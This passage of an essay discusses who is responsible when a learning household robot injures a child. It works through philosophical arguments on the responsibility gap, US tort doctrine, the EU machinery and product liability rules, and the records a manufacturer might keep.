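Matthias considers statistical prediction only in a footnote, where he writes that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. But if control required certainty about each movement, hardly anyone would control anything complicated. Makers of brakes and medicines can't rule out errors either, and courts still judge whether they kept the failure rate low enough.

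The premise about changing rules also doesn't apply to a robot with a frozen policy. Matthias considers even a fixed neural network a black box, but accepts that people can learn about its behaviour by testing it. His stronger claim is about machines that keep changing, because a test result may no longer hold the next day.

### Whether the replies settle blame

Marino and Tamburrini argue that responsibility does not always require control. Courts sometimes make parents pay for damage their children cause, and factory owners for damage their workers cause, even when no clear causal chain leads back to them. Pet owners are in a similar position. Producers may have to pay because they expect to profit, on the old principle that whoever gets the benefits should bear the burdens. For learning robots, society has to decide which kinds of damage it can accept and how to share out the compensation.

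This works for compensation, because the injured child's family can receive money from the manufacturer even if nobody could have controlled the robot. It does not settle who is to blame, and Marino and Tamburrini accept that lack of control may leave nobody morally responsible. Their example of parents is also weaker than the others, because the parents they describe had some control but failed to provide enough care or supervision.

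Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, rejects the premise that society has no choice. Engineers, funders, regulators and customers all influence which machines get built, and they could insist on ones that people can understand. She also separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one. People might decide to use a machine that nobody can control and still insist that somebody should answer for it. She uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which one party has to explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. People set up such relationships through laws, contracts and professional codes, whatever the machine is like.

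This works better for blame than the reply about compensation does, because it concerns an earlier decision. The manufacturer may not have controlled the robot's choice of the blanket, but it decided whether to sell the robot and what to test beforehand. Johnson also reports an argument by Nagenborg and colleagues that engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products, even ones they cannot control.

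But a manufacturer can be answerable without being guilty. It might explain what it did and persuade everybody that it took all reasonable care. Nobody would then be to blame for the harm, as is the case after many accidents. In Matthias's own example, a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. So what remains of the responsibility gap is not peculiar to learning machines. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

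### Whether surprise should defeat a claim

An American who sues for negligence must show that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability can matter even under "strict" liability, where the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) expects that useful robots, particularly when several interact, will sometimes "legitimately surprise all involved". There would then be a victim, but the law could not attribute the harm to anyone. He suggests that courts may need a test other than foreseeability, and that lawmakers may rely more on managing risk, as they do in finance and environmental protection.

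Calo suggests a new minor criminal offence for anyone who deploys a machine physically capable of a specific harm, if that harm then happens. This would require predicting only what the robot's body can do. But a humanoid's body can do so much that the offence would cover nearly every injury it might cause, however careful its owner had been.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, agrees that unexpected behaviour is a problem but argues that it arises from how the technology interacts with existing law. People can foresee that a new technology will cause some injury at some time, but they may not be able to foresee how or when. Many people also contribute to a robot's hardware and software, including through later updates. A programmer who wrote one part may have been unable to foresee what it would do in combination with the rest. Liability without fault would avoid this difficulty,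 but Balkin warns that it might discourage innovation and may not suit criminal law.

Balkin also expects people to be opportunistic. A company will claim credit for a robot's clever inventions, but call the robot's behaviour unpredictable when it breaks something. A court can therefore check how the robot was advertised. A manufacturer that said its robot "learns to handle anything it finds on your floor" will struggle to argue that it could not have expected the robot to handle a blanket.

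Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks the difficulty is exaggerated, because a court can infer fault from the circumstances. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule from an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but the court inferred carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses without it.

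Calo doubts that this rule will help much, because courts have traditionally required that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. In a hospital where several robots treat one patient, perhaps nobody has such control. The modern American version that Casey quotes for products is less demanding. It requires that the accident be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and that it not be solely the result of other causes. Robots also record what they do. If the tidying robot's log shows that the pull on the gripper rose from 3 to 55 newtons while the wheels kept turning, a court can conclude, without studying the network's weights, that a precaution was missing.

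Casey's evidence comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision. They reported at least 120 between 2014 and September 2018, including 86 while the car was driving itself. Investigators could establish who was at fault without examining the software, and in almost every case it was a human driver.

These reports are good evidence that logs make collisions easier to reconstruct, but weaker evidence that people can prove fault in a robot, since so few of the cases required it. Traffic law also sets out what each driver should have done. No similar code covers robots in living rooms, and even an exact log of how a robot pulled a blanket would not settle whether its maker should have tested for that.

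No court ruled on the argument in Casey's main case either. In December 2017 a Cruise car in San Francisco began to change lanes, moved back and hit a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed the motorcyclist, who sued Cruise's owner, General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors settled the claim in 2018.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and injured her companion. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and reaching for a phone he had dropped. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla knew drivers would rely on the system too much. The verdict shows that a driver's obvious carelessness does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. But because juries don't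 give reasons, the verdict sets no rule about which mistakes a manufacturer must expect.

### Four failures in one accident

Smart and colleagues offer courts a more detailed way to look for fault. They accept that nobody can fully control a robot, but point out that people can control how much they test it and what they tell one another about its limits. They distinguish the developer, who makes the underlying technology; the procurer, who turns it into a product; and the end-user. For the tidying robot, these are the company that trained the policy, the manufacturer and the owner.

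| Failure | What goes wrong | In the blanket accident |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Sensors or software misidentify something | The camera images show folds of cloth and no skin, so the policy treats child and blanket as laundry |
| Semantic | Software does not capture what people meant | The manufacturer asked for "a clear floor". The developer trained the robot to remove every movable object, but people meant only things that nobody was using |
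| Testing | A necessary test is missing or badly done | The robot picked up 400 blankets in tests, and all of them were empty |
| Warning | Users do not learn about a danger they could avoid | The manual recommends supervising children but does not mention that the robot cannot detect a person under a cover |

On this theory, the developer's duty was to tell the manufacturer that the policy might fail to recognise a covered person, so the developer is not necessarily at fault just because the camera could not see through cloth. If it gave that warning in writing and the manufacturer ignored it, most of the fault moves to the manufacturer. The developer bears more of the fault if the manufacturer had asked for a robot that leaves alone anything in use and the developer never explained that the policy could not tell whether something was in use.

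The clearest failure is that nobody ran a test with a weighted doll under a blanket, which would have revealed the problem in an afternoon. Smart and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything, and that developers choose tests by weighing the cost of each against how likely the situation is. This test would have cost little, and people often fall asleep under blankets.

A better warning would have helped only a little, because a toddler can fall asleep while an adult is in the kitchen. Smart and colleagues hold that if users cannot reasonably follow a warning, the product must be safe without it or stay off the market. A gripper that lets go when a blanket resists would meet that standard.

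The theory treats a failure to test as a fault, which gives it an advantage over asking only what the manufacturer knew. A manufacturer that avoids testing may know very little about its robot's defects, and if only actual knowledge counted, this ignorance would protect it.

It is harder to decide what a team should have foreseen when its robot accepts any instruction in ordinary language, because there is no end to the tests the robot might need. After an accident, the one test that would have prevented it looks obvious. Smart and colleagues leave open which tests matter most, so a court would still have to judge whether a sensible team would have chosen that test beforehand.

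They also write that only "unknown unknowns" are truly unforeseeable. Even those are foreseeable as a group. A maker might estimate from its failure log that 6% of future failures will be of new kinds, without knowing what those kinds will be. This is a reason to include precautions that don't depend on identifying the danger, such as limits on how hard the robot can pull.

### What the EU requires before sale

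The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery. According to the *EU AI Act and Machinery Compliance Dossier*, it applies from 20 January 2027, apart from a few provisions that started earlier. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess risks before sale, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that departs from the instructions because of "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers must first try to remove each hazard through design, then add protective measures, and warn users only about the risks that remain.

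The annex has additional rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. The risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of that behaviour. Section 1.2.1 adds requirements for the control system:

- It must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
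- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

For all machinery, the section also prohibits changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if they could create a hazard. A log of interventions and new safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

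A maker can enforce the movement space with hard limits, such as a program that stops the wheels at the kitchen door, but the task is harder to define. In the blanket accident, the robot stayed in the living room and did what "clear the floor" literally means, so it may have stayed within both limits. A careful risk assessment would have been more likely than these limits to prevent the accident.

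It isn't clear which robots count as self-evolving. On a narrow reading, only those that keep learning after sale do. The annex gives this reading some support by referring to an "intended evolution" and a "learning phase". Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters, but it reads the regulation as being about what a system can do. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* concludes that even a model trained entirely before sale may count if its behaviour adapts during operation.

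Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from a broad reading. But the narrow reading is awkward because it would apply the additional rules to a robot that adjusts its grip slightly at home and not to one with a far more complicated frozen policy. Robots whose makers regularly replace the frozen policy with a retrained one fall somewhere between these two cases.

The answer also affects costs. *EU Machinery Regulation*, from Nemko, another certification company, explains that if AI performs a safety function, the maker can no longer certify the machine without an assessment by an independent body. A maker can reduce its exposure to this dispute by using fixed programs for safety functions and leaving only the tidying to the learned policy.

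Official guidance may settle the question. In November 2025 the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expected the European Commission to publish guidance during 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended the machinery rules in July 2026, entering into force on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The *EU AI Act and Machinery Compliance Dossier* describes a provisional agreement to handle AI in machinery through delegated acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law.

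The tidying robot may be exempt from all of this. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if certain other EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them, and a home robot with Wi-Fi could well qualify. The exclusion would not apply to the same robot sold to hotels, because that is not domestic use.

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers robots in homes and treats software as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. The child's family would have to show that the robot was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but they would not have to prove that anybody was careless.

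Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias, by contrast, treated the machine's capacity to change as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

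A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that sends the tidying robot a new policy every month therefore can't escape liability by proving that the original policy was safe.

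Another defence also depends on foreseeability. A manufacturer may avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. The defence would fail in the blanket accident, since a test with a doll would have revealed the defect.

The directive also makes complicated products easier to challenge. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. As in Casey's argument, the family would not have to explain the network. But a successful claim would not show that anybody deserved blame. Deciding that would still require examining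 what the developer and manufacturer did.

### Records to keep

Whether a maker should have foreseen an accident depends on what people knew, or could easily have found out, on a particular date. The following records would let an investigator answer the question for the tidying robot without relying on people's memories:

- A dated list of hazards from before release, including those the team dismissed and its reasons. If "person under a cover" is on the list, the dispute is about the precaution. If it is missing, the investigator can ask how the team drew up the list.
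- All test results, including failures, and the tests that the team considered but did not run, with their estimated cost and the likelihood of the situation.
- What the manufacturer asked the developer for, and what the developer told it about the policy's limits.
- Every version of the policy, its settings and the separate safety software, with the date on which each robot installed it.
- The manual and warnings that came with each version.
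- The robot's instructions, commands, joint positions and forces, and any action by an alarm or safety filter.
- The camera images from the minute before any collision, emergency stop or unusual pull.
- Complaints and near misses, with the date on which each arrived and what the maker did about it.

Camera images take up most of the space. Three cameras, each taking ten 100-kilobyte images a second, produce 3 megabytes a second, or 54 gigabytes in five hours of work. One minute takes up 180 megabytes. The robot can continually overwrite images more than a minute old and save the last minute only when something goes wrong, which also avoids keeping a film of the family's daily life.

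If the policy uses random numbers, the robot should also store the starting value from which the computer generates them. At eight bytes for each 0.4-second chunk, these values take up 0.36 megabytes in five hours. With the saved images and these values, engineers can rerun the policy and get very nearly the same commands. They can also run the previous version on the same images to see whether an update caused the mistake.

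The retention periods in the machinery rules are too short for this purpose. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and can usually claim for up to ten years after the product went on sale. A manufacturer that deletes the log after one year may lose evidence that would have cleared it.

Complaints need particular care because they change what is foreseeable. If three owners reported in March that the robot had tugged at a blanket with somebody under it, the manufacturer can hardly call an accident in May unforeseeable.
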